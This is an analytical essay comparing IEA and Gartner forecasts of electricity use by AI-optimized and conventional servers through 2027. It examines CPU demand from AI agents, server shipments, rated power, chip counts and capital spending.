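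The IEA had conceded part of this in the report itself. It used accelerated servers as a stand-in for AI because nobody has comprehensive data on what data centers' servers are doing. That measure misses AI on conventional servers and includes scientific simulations on accelerated ones. The 2026 report goes further by giving separate figures for AI-focused data centers, which made up just under 25% of the total in 2024. Most of the increase from the earlier figure comes from adding cooling and other overhead. The 2026 report therefore addresses the complaint about vagueness better than the complaint about AI on conventional servers.

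The date of parity depends heavily on AI servers' starting share. If they actually used 93 TWh in 2024 instead of 62, and conventional servers used correspondingly less, AI servers would overtake conventional servers in 2028 at the IEA's growth rates. McKinsey's much higher share for AI doesn't support a higher starting figure, because McKinsey sorts demand by type of work, not type of server. Evidence that more accelerators are running, or that they draw more power, than the IEA and Gartner assume would support one.

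### Is the slower growth plausible?

The IEA's projection of total data center electricity use has held up so far. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that total use rose 17% that year and use at AI-focused sites rose 50%. The agency had expected electricity use by accelerated servers to grow by an average of 30% a year, which is still possible if growth slows. For AI-focused use to be 465 TWh in 2030, it now has to grow by about 25% a year. If it rises by 50% again in 2026, it can grow by only 19% a year after that.

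Planned spending makes an abrupt slowdown in 2026 hard to believe. The IEA reports that leading cloud and AI infrastructure companies have announced a 75% increase in capital expenditure for the year, to $715 billion. Yet it projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centers, which grew by about 52 TWh in 2025, will grow by an average of 62 TWh a year from then to 2030, about a fifth more. Gartner estimates that electricity use by AI-optimized servers grew by 43 TWh in 2025 and will grow by 80 TWh in 2026. That 85% rise is much closer to the increase in spending. Spending is an imperfect guide to electricity use, because memory has become far more expensive and some of the money pays for buildings whose servers arrive later. Even so, it supports Gartner's forecast of faster growth this year better than it supports the IEA's average.

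The IEA's shipment figures raise a similar doubt. The IEA projects that operators will be adding around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030. If those servers draw half their capacity on average, as computing equipment does overall in the IEA's figures, each year's additions would use about 88 TWh a year. Some would replace older machines, so the net increase would be smaller. Gartner forecasts a net increase of nearly 88 TWh in 2026, four years earlier.

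The IEA kept its Base Case partly for financial reasons, although it knows that investment and project plans suggest higher growth. Its projection already requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centers between 2026 and 2030. AI companies can't pay for all of that themselves, so growth depends on lenders and shareholders continuing to provide money. From October 2025 to February 2026, the market value of the big cloud companies stagnated, and newer AI cloud firms lost almost all their gains since the previous March. This is a good reason to doubt that 84% growth can last, but a weaker reason to doubt the forecast for 2026, because companies had already announced their budgets for that year. Gartner itself forecasts that growth will slow to 48% in 2027.

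The evidence on conventional computing is thinner, and estimates differ even for 2025, which is already over. If AI-focused data centers grew by 50% that year, they account for at most 52 of the 69 TWh that the IEA estimates the industry added, and conventional data centers added at least 17 TWh, or about 5.5%. Gartner estimates that conventional servers' electricity use rose by only 0.9%, and when a proportional share of overhead is included, conventional use fell slightly. The IEA points out that every global figure for past consumption is a modeled estimate, so it remains uncertain whether conventional computing grew in 2025.

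## Whether AI agents will make conventional servers grow again

Sales of conventional servers have risen sharply in 2026, and the companies that make their processors attribute much of the increase to AI agents. An agent is a program in which an AI model plans a task, calls other software to carry out a step, and uses the result to choose the next step. The model runs on accelerators, but the software it calls mostly runs on CPUs. If agents create enough work for CPUs, Gartner's forecast that conventional servers' electricity use will grow 1.2% in 2026 and 2.4% in 2027 is too low.

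When a chatbot answers a question, the CPU does little more than convert the text into a form the model can process and convert the answer back. Quartz's *AI shifts from chatbots to autonomous agents* puts the GPU's share of that work at perhaps 90%. An agent fixing a software bug may search hundreds of files, edit a few, run the program's tests and start over if they fail. These steps run on CPUs, and an expensive GPU may sit idle in the meantime, so operators have good reason to buy enough CPUs to keep their GPUs busy.

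The demand surprised even chipmakers. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said in January 2026 that six months earlier every major cloud customer had expected to need more powerful CPUs but not necessarily more of them, according to Quartz. Orders for more units then surged in the second half of 2025. The customers' mistake matters because conventional servers' electricity use would stay flat only if something close to what they had expected came true.

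### What AMD and Intel have reported

AMD and Intel both had their best results of the year in the autumn. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's data center revenue rose 97% in the third quarter, to $8.5 billion. That figure includes GPUs, but AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to enterprises also each more than doubled, while the company had expected growth of just over 80%. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, called agents "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud". She expects server revenue to double again in 2027, according to *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026).

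Intel's data center and AI revenue rose 78% to $7.3 billion, its fastest growth in 15 years, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). In Martin's *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand* (2026), chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said he was disappointed that Intel had been unable to meet demand.

The model behind an agent still needs accelerators, so it is misleading for Wheatley to attribute AMD's growth to agents running "much more efficiently on CPUs than they can on GPUs". Su says in Wccftech's *AMD's Lisa Su pushes back on GPU cannibalization fears* that accelerators run the models and the agents then "spawn" tasks for CPUs. She calls the CPU demand "largely additive" to GPU demand and expects CPUs to take a growing percentage of each gigawatt of computing that customers install.

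Revenue is a poor guide to electricity use, though. TrendForce's *2026 Agentic AI Wave* (2026) reports that Intel and AMD were both preparing price increases for the end of the first quarter. Customers may also be buying more expensive processors with more cores. AMD, which has an interest in a large forecast, projected in a July presentation that the market for data center CPUs would grow from about $26 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2030, or 53% a year (AMD, 2026). Part of that money would be spent on CPUs inside GPU servers, and Gartner presumably counts the electricity those servers use as AI-optimized.

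### How many servers are shipping

IDC's figures are more useful here because IDC counts servers as well as revenue. They come from *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). IDC's nearest equivalent to conventional servers is its "non-accelerated" category. The last column shows the number of units, calculated as revenue divided by average price.

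| Second quarter of 2026 | Change in units from a year earlier | Average price | Change in price | Units shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-accelerated servers | +16.7% | nearly $13,000 | +33.5% | about 4.0 million |
| GPU servers | −10.8% | nearly $170,200 | +43.6% | about 0.5 million |

Together, the rises in units and prices increased revenue from non-accelerated servers by about 56% (1.167 × 1.335 = 1.558). Higher prices account for most of that increase, and probably for some of AMD's and Intel's growth too.

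Unit counts can be a misleading guide to electricity use. Operators bought about a tenth fewer GPU servers than a year earlier, yet Gartner expects AI-optimized servers' electricity use to rise 84% in 2026.

In *Global server market and shipments, 2026*, a forecast from the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, Hsiao (2026) expects full-year server shipments to grow 19.2%, to nearly 20 million units, because companies need more CPUs for agents. Five months later, IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) put the growth at only about 12%. Both forecasts include servers with accelerators, but conventional machines make up most of the units. Although its overall figure is lower than Hsiao's, IDC says it is raising its forecast for non-accelerated servers because agents and other uses of AI models are adding demand for them.

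Some of the servers that shipped in the second quarter may not be running yet, in which case they count as shipments but use no electricity. Stolarski and colleagues describe customers buying parts and finished systems earlier than usual to avoid higher prices and shortages. They consider this pattern consistent with building up stocks, "rather than a change in underlying demand". If customers are buying next year's servers now, shipments could also grow more slowly in 2027.

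### How much of an agent's work falls on the CPU

The best-known measurements come from Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Intel, in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, originally titled *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*. They timed five agents on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel CPU and a mid-range Nvidia GPU. The other had a 72-core Nvidia CPU and a faster GPU, the H200.

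The table shows results from the faster machine. Running time is for requests handled one at a time, and the energy ranges cover batches of 1 to 128 requests. Energy includes only what each chip used above its idle level, about 140 watts for both the CPU and the GPU.

| What the agent does | Tools' share of running time | CPU's share of energy above idle |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions from a 115 GB document collection | up to 89% | 61% |
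| Searches the web and summarizes pages | 40–45% for summarizing | 42–57% |
| Models the shapes of molecules | 88% for heavy molecules | 35–60% |
| Writes and runs code | up to 65% | 10–33% |
| Solves math problems with a remote calculator | about 23% | 11–18% |

The coding agent spent up to 65% of its time running code, but the CPU accounted for only 10–16% of the energy above idle when the machine handled a few requests at a time. This is probably because running one piece of code keeps only a few of the CPU's 72 cores busy, while a GPU draws a lot of power whenever it generates text. The CPU's share reached 33% when the machine handled 128 requests at once.

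With a faster GPU, the CPU also accounted for more of the waiting time. On the slower machine, the coding agent spent only 25–38% of its time running code. If accelerators keep improving faster than CPUs, operators will need more CPU capacity for each accelerator. This is one of the better arguments for lasting demand, but the experiment probably overstates the CPU's share of energy for the largest commercial agents because Raj and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Larger models need more accelerators for the same request, while searching a file takes the same amount of CPU work.

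In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of a whole server, including its fans and power supplies, while a coding agent worked on 50 software problems. The server had two CPUs and two GPUs. It drew 1,406 watts on average, of which the GPUs used 55.9% and the CPUs 23.7%. When the agent ran tools, the GPUs' combined draw fell from around 800 watts to 150.

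The CPUs drew 333 watts during this work, slightly less than the roughly 340 they drew when the same server answered ordinary chatbot requests. The agent used far more energy per word mainly because it handled one task at a time, while the chatbot answered up to about 20 people at once. If this holds for larger systems, agents increase CPU electricity use mostly by keeping machines busy for longer and by making operators buy more of them.

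How many more they buy depends on the ratio of CPUs to GPUs. TrendForce's *AI Inference Era* (2026) forecasts that this ratio will move from 1:8 toward 1:1 in data centers that run models for users. The server in Luo's experiment had a ratio of 1:1, and its CPUs used 30% of the combined CPU and GPU power. With the same chips at 1:8, the CPUs' share would be about 5%.

These figures give a rough upper limit on the effect. If GPUs use 60% of the 258 TWh that Gartner forecasts for AI-optimized servers in 2027, they will use 155 TWh. In Luo's server, the CPUs drew 0.42 watts for each watt drawn by GPUs. If the CPU-to-GPU ratio rose from 1:8 to 1:1 worldwide, and all the added CPUs went into separate conventional servers, they would use about 57 TWh a year. That would almost eliminate the 58 TWh lead over conventional servers that Gartner forecasts for AI-optimized servers in 2027.

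The real effect by 2027 will be far smaller. The accelerators in large data centers often draw two or three times as much power as the cards Luo tested, which cuts the CPUs' power use relative to the accelerators' by at least half. Many of these data centers also train models, and operators won't replace the layout of every existing site in a year. The system integrator Martin interviewed said his enterprise customers are not yet building data centers for agents that need one CPU per GPU.

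### Why shipments can rise while electricity stays flat

New servers add to electricity use only to the extent that they use more than the machines operators switch off. A simple equation for the fleet, meaning all the servers in operation, shows how this works:

growth in use = s × r − d

Here s is the number of servers added in a year as a share of the fleet at the start of that year, r is the average power draw of a new server relative to the fleet average, and d is the share of the fleet that operators retire. The equation assumes that retired servers draw the fleet average and that the remaining servers' draw doesn't change.

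A group of 100 servers that each draw one unit of power uses 100 units. If operators replace 20 of them with 16 new servers that draw 1.25 units each, the new servers use 20 units and total consumption stays the same. If operators instead replace those 20 with 24 servers that draw 1.3 units each, the new servers use 31.2 units and total consumption rises by 11%.

The table starts from the case with no growth and changes one or two things at a time. The numbers are illustrative because nobody publishes all three terms for the world's server fleet.

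| Case | s | r | d | Growth in electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New servers only make up for retired ones | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Shipments 12% higher, IDC's forecast for 2026 | 0.179 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 2.4% |
| Shipments 19.2% higher, DIGITIMES's forecast | 0.191 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 3.8% |
| Shipments 19.2% higher and fewer retirements | 0.191 | 1.25 | 0.15 | 8.8% |
| Shipments 50% higher and hungrier servers | 0.24 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 11.2% |

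Even DIGITIMES's forecast adds less than four percentage points to growth in electricity use, because a year's new servers use only about a fifth of the fleet's power. Some of that increase would show up in the following year's total, since servers arrive throughout the year. But the effect would accumulate if shipments stayed at the higher level, because the fleet would keep growing the next year too.

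Preventing the 2027 crossing would require electricity use to grow 15.6% a year. With r and d as in the first case, that would take two consecutive years of shipments 78% above the level that keeps electricity use flat. Even the IEA's 9% growth rate would require shipments 45% above that level. Shipment growth of 12–19% would support neither rate unless new servers draw much more power than old ones or operators stop retiring machines.

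### What is known about each term

*Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports that shortages of memory, storage chips, CPUs and hard drives limited sales of non-accelerated servers in the first quarter, while demand stayed strong. It says the segment's revenue fell slightly, but subtracting its figures for accelerated servers from the total gives a rise of about 16%. The reported fall may refer to servers with x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make, whose revenue was down 2.9%.

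The shortages have not ended. IDC expects high memory prices to last at least through the second half of 2027. Intel faces three other problems, Martin reported: manufacturing delays on one line of chips, an industry-wide shortage of the material chips are mounted on, and an October explosion that killed two workers at its factory in Israel. AMD says it has secured the parts it needs to supply more next year. The shortages therefore make very rapid growth unlikely in 2026, but growth could accelerate in 2027, when customers may receive some of the machines they couldn't get this year.

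The power draw of a new server is harder to estimate, and it could matter more than the number sold. In its July presentation, AMD listed current server processors rated from 300 to 500 watts, plus a new one of its own rated at 600. Memory, other parts and power losses add to the processors' draw. AMD estimates that a rack of 192 of its previous 500-watt processors would draw 144 kilowatts. That is 750 watts per processor, or 1,500 watts for a two-processor server.

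At 20% utilization, a server with two 500-watt processors would draw about 720 watts by the IEA's rule. The world's average conventional server probably uses less than half of that. IDC's figures imply that about 13.5 million non-accelerated servers shipped in 2025, if the second quarter was typical. If servers last five years, roughly 68 million are running, and Gartner's 193 TWh works out at about 325 watts each. The server with two 500-watt processors would then have an r of 2.2. If all new servers were like it, even replacing 20 old servers with 16 new ones, as in the first example, would raise electricity use by 15%.

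Most new servers can't have two of those 500-watt processors, because they sell for too little. Each processor has a list price of $11,988, so two cost almost twice as much as the average non-accelerated server. Cloud companies, the most likely buyers of the largest processors, pay less than list price, but the average buyer must still be getting a much smaller machine. An r of 1.25 may well be too low for a fleet that the big cloud companies increasingly own, but 2.2 is too high for the market as a whole.

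Larger servers also let operators replace old servers with fewer new ones. On a standard test of processor throughput, AMD estimates that its new two-processor server scores 4,900, against 2,740 for the previous generation. That is 79% more work for 20% more rated processor power, so 56 new servers could do the work of 100 old ones with about a third less processor power. An operator who made this replacement could handle about 50% more work without using more electricity. These are AMD's own estimates for its best product, and few operators use a new server as fully as a benchmark does.

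The evidence on retirements is mixed. DIGITIMES's *Global server market, 1Q 2026* (2026) reports that traditional enterprises began replacing servers early this year because prices were rising and they wanted to run agents. Replacement raises both shipments and retirements, so it adds much less to electricity use than expansion does. However, a 33.5% price increase also gives operators a reason to keep old servers for another year, and the IEA already expected longer lifetimes. As the table shows, retiring 15% of the fleet instead of 20% adds five percentage points to growth.

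The equation probably also overstates how much electricity operators save by switching off old servers. If retired machines draw only 80% of the fleet average because their processors are smaller, consumption in the first case rises by 4%.

Servers that are already running have spare capacity for agents. Under the IEA's formula, raising utilization from 20% to 25% gives 25% more work for 6.8% more electricity. Better software can also fit more work on the same machine. Raj and colleagues increased the number of requests a server handled by 70%, mostly by limiting how many it started at once so that they didn't compete for CPU cores. Gains like these hold down purchases but make existing servers draw somewhat more power, which Gartner's nearly flat forecast may or may not account for.

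Gartner's 1.2% growth forecast for 2026 looks low. It dates from the first quarter, before the second-quarter rise in non-accelerated shipments and IDC's upward revision. Growth of 3–5% would fit the shipment figures better, and higher growth is possible if new servers draw much more power than old ones. But AI-optimized servers would still overtake conventional ones in electricity use in 2027 if Gartner is right about AI servers. Even if shipments were 15% above the flat level in 2026 and then rose by another 50% in 2027, conventional servers would use 228 TWh in 2027, 30 TWh less than AI-optimized ones.

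### How electricity use stayed flat in the 2010s

Data centers' electricity use has stayed nearly flat during a computing boom before. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) estimated that the world's data centers used 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010. Over the same period, the amount of computing they did, measured by the number of workloads running, rose by 550%.

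The electricity a typical server needed for each computation fell by a factor of four, as processors became more efficient and drew less power while idle. At the same time, virtualization raised the average number of workloads on each server fivefold, so operators needed far fewer new machines. Storage drives needed about a ninth as much power per terabyte. Companies also moved their work out of small server rooms, which had handled 79% of workloads in 2010, and into cloud data centers, which handled 89% by 2018. The cloud data centers used more of their servers' capacity and spent less electricity on cooling.

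Processors are still becoming more efficient. Quadrupling efficiency over eight years is equivalent to a gain of 19% a year. AMD estimates that its 2026 processors do 49% more work per watt than its 2024 ones, a gain of about 22% a year, although that compares flagship products rather than typical servers. This suggests that the hardware improvements that helped keep electricity use flat for a decade are continuing.

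Most of the other savings were one-time gains. An operator can move from one workload per server to five, but can't repeat that increase every eight years. The shift to the cloud was also nearly complete by 2018. Some idle capacity remains, especially in small company data centers. Cooling has less room for improvement, and further gains would lower Gartner's infrastructure figure but not its server figure.

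Masanet and colleagues expected the remaining savings to absorb another doubling of computing with almost no increase in electricity, but they did not promise that the savings would last indefinitely. Smith and colleagues' estimates imply that the number of servers without accelerators in the United States rose from around 16 million in 2018 to 26.7 million in 2024, or more than 8% a year. Unless the average server's power draw fell, their electricity use grew at a similar rate. That rate is close to the IEA's forecast for conventional servers and far above Gartner's, though growth may have been faster in the United States than in the rest of the world.

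The 2010s therefore show that computing can grow a lot without raising electricity use, but they are weak evidence that conventional servers' electricity use will stay flat now. Efficiency gains of around 20% a year can offset computing growth of about the same rate. It is still unclear whether AI agents will make demand for conventional computing grow faster than that, and a few quarters of chip sales are not enough to tell.

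### When an AI server counts as conventional

Agents also make the labels "AI-optimized" and "conventional" less informative. AMD divides the demand from agents among three kinds of server. In GPU servers, CPUs prepare data and keep the accelerators supplied. Separate CPU servers provide "sandboxes", closed-off spaces where agents can run code without damaging anything else. General-purpose servers run the websites, databases and other programs that agents use.

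Only the GPU servers clearly belong in Gartner's AI segment. A sandbox server has no accelerator, so it would probably count as conventional under Gartner's definition, even if it runs only agents. Manufacturers now sell whole racks of these servers. Nvidia introduced one in March 2026 and Arm announced two more that month, according to TrendForce. Kovar reported that a rack of AMD's new processors holds up to 144 processors. Gartner could reasonably put these racks in either segment and has not said publicly which it chooses.

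IDC's definition can also miss some AI servers, because Stolarski and colleagues count a server as non-accelerated if the customer adds the accelerator later. AMD now sells a GPU card, rated at 450 to 600 watts, that is designed to fit into standard servers. If a company buys an ordinary server and installs the card itself, IDC will have recorded the resulting AI machine as a conventional server. Forecasters who use shipment data like these will count some AI electricity in the conventional total.

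Conversely, GPU servers do some conventional computing. CPUs took 23.7% of the power in Luo's experiment, partly to run shell commands and software tests that any ordinary server could have run. All of that electricity would count as AI-optimized server power. If an operator moved the tests to a separate sandbox server, the electricity they used would count as conventional, even though the agent would be doing the same work.

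The effect on Gartner's comparison could be large. If sandbox servers added 20 TWh to the world's electricity use in 2027 beyond what Gartner expected, that would take about 6 million processors drawing an average of 375 watts each. That average is half of AMD's estimate for the 500-watt model and its share of the rack.

| 2027 (TWh) | AI-optimized | Conventional | AI-optimized lead |
|---|---|---|---|
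| Gartner's forecast | 258 | 200 | 58 |
| Sandbox servers counted as conventional | 258 | 220 | 38 |
| Sandbox servers counted as AI-optimized | 278 | 200 | 78 |

AI-optimized servers' lead over conventional ones doubles or halves depending on how the same machines are classified. If agents instead needed sandbox servers that used 60 TWh, and Gartner counted those as conventional, AI-optimized servers would not overtake conventional ones in 2027. Servers bought for AI would still be using 318 of the 518 TWh, or 61%.

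## How much electricity AI servers draw and why it rises

However forecasters sort the new CPU servers, most of the growth in Gartner's table comes from machines full of accelerators. Outsiders can roughly estimate how much electricity those machines use by multiplying four numbers:

electricity = servers in service × rated power of each × average share of rated power drawn × hours

A current Nvidia rack, a cabinet of 72 accelerators and supporting hardware, is rated at 130 kilowatts. If it draws 60% of that on average, it uses 130 × 0.6 × 8,760 ≈ 683,000 kilowatt-hours a year. About 117,000 such racks, containing 8.4 million accelerators, would use the 80 TWh that Gartner expects AI-optimized servers to add in 2026.

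The hours of operation are certain, except for servers that start running partway through a year. Manufacturers publish the rated power. Analysts have to infer the number of servers in service from sales, and their figure for the average share of rated power that servers draw is closer to a guess.

### Rated power

The IEA compares three generations of Nvidia rack, using Nvidia's own data.

| Generation | Rated power per accelerator | Accelerators per rack | Rated power per rack |
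|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (2020) | 400 W | 32 | about 13 kW |
| Blackwell (current in April 2026) | 1,000 W | 72 | 130 kW |
| Rubin (announced) | not given | not given | 600 kW |

According to the IEA, the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator could then have the same peak electricity demand as 65 households, and the cooling system would have to remove all of that energy as heat.

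The 11-fold figure probably overstates the change. Between Ampere and Blackwell, the power of each chip rose by a factor of 2.5 and the number of chips in a rack by a factor of 2.25, which together give a 5.6-fold increase. The rest seems to come from an inconsistent starting figure. The IEA describes the 13 kW as including CPUs, networking and storage, but 32 accelerators at 400 watts each would draw 12.8 kW on their own. In the Blackwell rack, the accelerators account for only 72 of the 130 kW. If the other parts had taken the same share in 2020, an Ampere rack would have been rated at about 23 kW, and density would have risen less than sixfold by 2025.

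Rack density is a poor guide to electricity consumption, because an operator who fits more chips into each rack needs fewer racks. The rated power per accelerator, including its share of the power used by the rest of the rack, is more useful. It is 1.8 kW for Blackwell, so a server with eight accelerators would come to about 14 kW. AMD's estimate for a large new conventional server works out to 1.5 kW, and the average conventional server in operation probably draws only about 325 watts.

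### The share of rated power that servers draw

The IEA's rule for servers in general is that an idle machine draws 35% of its rated power. Under that rule, a server that draws 60% of its rated power on average is 38% utilized, and one that draws 80% is 69% utilized. Where AI servers fall in that range depends partly on whether they are training models or running them.

In training, thousands of accelerators calculate at the same moment, pause to exchange results, and start again, so their power use rises and falls together. The IEA, citing Elevate Energy Consulting, reports that power use at AI data centers can swing by tens of megawatts in less than a second, around half of their rated capacity. A cluster that spent three quarters of its time at full power and the rest at half power would average 87.5% of full power. The real average could be quite different, because the reported swings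 don't show how long each phase lasts. Operators can smooth the swings with software, but this may waste electricity and raise the average.

Inference servers are partly idle at quiet times of day. Agents add more gaps, as in Luo's experiment, where the GPUs had no work while tools ran. A large commercial service can fill many of those gaps with other users' requests, which a test with one agent can't measure.

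Smith and colleagues' estimates for 2030 showed how much this factor can change the result. The 60% used below is a working assumption, and anything from 50% to 80% seems defensible.

### Could enough servers arrive in 2026?

Gartner's extra 80 TWh is an average draw of 9.1 GW over a year (8,760 hours). If servers draw 60% of their rated power on average, that equals about 15 GW of additional server capacity. The table shows how this capacity changes with the percentage of rated power drawn.

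| Average share of rated power | Net new servers for 80 TWh more in 2026 | Net new servers for 83 TWh more in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22.8 GW | 23.7 GW |
| 50% | 18.3 GW | 18.9 GW |
| 60% | 15.2 GW | 15.8 GW |
| 80% | 11.4 GW | 11.8 GW |

These additions are net of retirements and run roughly from mid-year to mid-year, because a year's consumption reflects the average number of servers running during it.

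Memory supply limits how many servers manufacturers can build. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast type that accelerators need, can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. If new servers draw 60% of their rated power on average, Gartner's 2026 forecast requires about three fifths of that amount. The forecast would exceed the limit only if they averaged less than 37%, which is barely more than an idle machine draws.

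Chip counts are better evidence of what manufacturers shipped than a ceiling on what they could ship. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that running every AI chip sold by five large manufacturers as of the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. It multiplies the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then multiplies the total by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, networking, cooling and other infrastructure. The chips alone account for about 12 GW.

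Turning that into electricity used by servers in 2025 takes several more steps.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Rated power of AI chips sold by the end of 2025 (30 ÷ 2.5) | 12 GW |
| Add the rest of the server and rack (× 1.8) | 21.7 GW |
| Leave out chips not yet running (× 0.8) | 17.3 GW |
| Go back to the middle of 2025 (÷ 1.41) | 12.3 GW |
| Assume an average draw of 60% (× 0.6) | 7.4 GW |
| Convert to a year's electricity (× 8.76) | 64 TWh |

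The factor of 1.8 comes from the Blackwell rack. The 0.8 comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia accelerator, by the end of 2025, and that the equivalent of about 16 million was running, if chips take three months to enter service. Dividing by 1.41, the square root of two, assumes that the fleet's power doubled over the year.

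Gartner's figure for 2025 is 95 TWh, 1.5 times the estimate from this calculation. To use that much, the servers counted here would have needed to average 88% of their rated power. The count could also be too low. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold on either side of the central estimate, and the high end would be just enough to account for the difference. Gartner may also include more equipment in its AI segment than accelerators and the racks around them.

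Either way, the chip count doesn't support the claim that official estimates attribute too little electricity use to AI, a criticism Alex de Vries made of the IEA's first report. The count can't settle the question, though, because it leaves out AI that runs on conventional servers.

### Where the chip counts come from

Few chipmakers disclose how many accelerators they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates the missing figures. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides revenue by estimated prices, and it can check the Nvidia result against shipments Nvidia has disclosed. AMD doesn't usually separate its GPU revenue from its CPU revenue, so Epoch AI has to estimate that split as well. For Google's TPUs, it starts from the AI revenue of Broadcom, the chip designer that supplies them.

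Amazon's chips are harder to count. Two campuses built for the AI company Anthropic held an estimated 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in January 2026. If these sites had about half of all Trainium2 chips, the total was about 2.5 million, with a range of 2 to 3 million. Estimates for Huawei differ even more. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Huawei accelerators for 2025, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China.

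Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters little while sales grow so fast, because most existing computing power is less than two years old.

### Does a lower starting point delay the crossing?

Evidence from chips and buildings points to faster growth in AI servers' electricity use than the 84% Gartner forecasts for 2026. So even if these servers used 64 TWh in 2025 rather than 95, they need not take longer to overtake conventional servers. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The IEA estimates that leading AI chips do 30–40% more work per watt each year, which implies that power use has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Using satellite images, the IEA also estimated that 21 large AI data centers in the United States had tripled their capacity in 18 months to more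 than 6 GW, or slightly more than doubled it each year.

Individual companies can grow even faster. OpenAI's computing capacity rose from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The largest AI developers and newest sites are likely to grow faster than the whole fleet, so assuming a doubling each year is more cautious than extrapolating from their growth.

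If AI servers' electricity use doubles each year from 64 TWh in 2025, it will reach 128 TWh in 2026 and 256 TWh in 2027, almost exactly Gartner's 2027 forecast of 258 TWh. But the second doubling would require about 24.5 GW of net new servers, which is as much as the memory supply allows. If operators added only as much capacity in 2027 as in 2026, AI servers would use 193 TWh in 2027, slightly less than the 200 TWh Gartner expects conventional servers to use.

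With this lower starting point, whether AI servers overtake conventional servers by the end of 2027 depends heavily on growth that year, which hardly matters on Gartner's own numbers. It also depends on the guess about average draw. Raising that guess from 60% to 63% would put AI servers slightly ahead at the end of 2027 even if additions stayed at the 2026 level.

Construction under way suggests that there will be buildings for the servers. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast about 50 GW of new data center capacity in 2027, for all kinds of computing. They count more than 24 GW at 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction, most of them over half finished. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells the data behind the forecast, and they report that an investor who saw an earlier version guessed that only about 25 GW would be built. Even 25 GW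 would be enough for the 16 GW of servers that Gartner's 2027 growth implies, with room for cooling, but not for another doubling from the lower starting point.

*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) cites the IEA's November report on 93 large planned "AI factories", which are data centers designed specifically for AI. Their combined projected capacity is around 50 GW.

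### What the spending buys

Companies' capital expenditure, which pays for new servers, exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and they plan to raise it by 75% in 2026, according to the IEA.

Spending offers another rough check on the 80 TWh. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data center, including its computing equipment, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity. The servers that raise consumption in 2026 come mostly from spending in the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which totals about $560 billion if spending was even within each year. At the IEA's prices, that buys 11 to 14 GW. This is somewhat less than the 15 GW of servers that Gartner's forecast requires if they draw 60% of their capacity on average, but it is enough if they average closer to 80%.

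The comparison is rough, with errors in both directions. Some of the money goes to conventional servers, offices, warehouses and buildings that will open later, while many AI servers belong to companies outside the group. Still, the chip count and the spending both suggest that Gartner's numbers are easier to reach if AI servers run well above 60% of rated power.

Companies will find it harder to raise spending by another 75%. The IEA expects the big cloud companies to spend almost all of their 2026 operating cash flow on capital expenditure, and AI companies already issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts five of the largest spenders on track to invest more than their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

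### From training to inference

A company trains a model for a limited time, but the finished model uses electricity for as long as people send it requests. Electricity use therefore depends increasingly on how much people use AI and less on how many new models companies develop.

Gartner (2026) forecast in August that worldwide spending on rented AI infrastructure would reach $42 billion in 2026, with $23.3 billion going to inference and $19 billion to training. Inference would account for 55% of spending in 2026 and 59% in 2027. These figures cover only a small part of the market. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is more than Gartner's worldwide total. Gartner must be leaving out at least some of the largest contracts, as well as the servers that companies like Google and Meta own and use themselves. Its split probably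 describes ordinary businesses better than it describes the companies that use the most power.

AI computing is shifting toward inference, but for the biggest users of accelerators the split was about even in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between inference and research that year, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Much of the research share goes to experiments and to models that never reach the public (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). McKinsey also puts training's power use slightly above inference's in 2025. The IEA considers that AI's energy consumption has already shifted "decisively" to inference, which is a stronger claim than the evidence from the largest developers supports.

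A shift from training to inference could slow the growth in electricity use somewhat, because operators can keep training clusters busy day and night more easily than inference servers. If the shift lowered the fleet's average draw from 70% to 60% of rated power, the same servers would use 14% less electricity.

### More users and longer tasks

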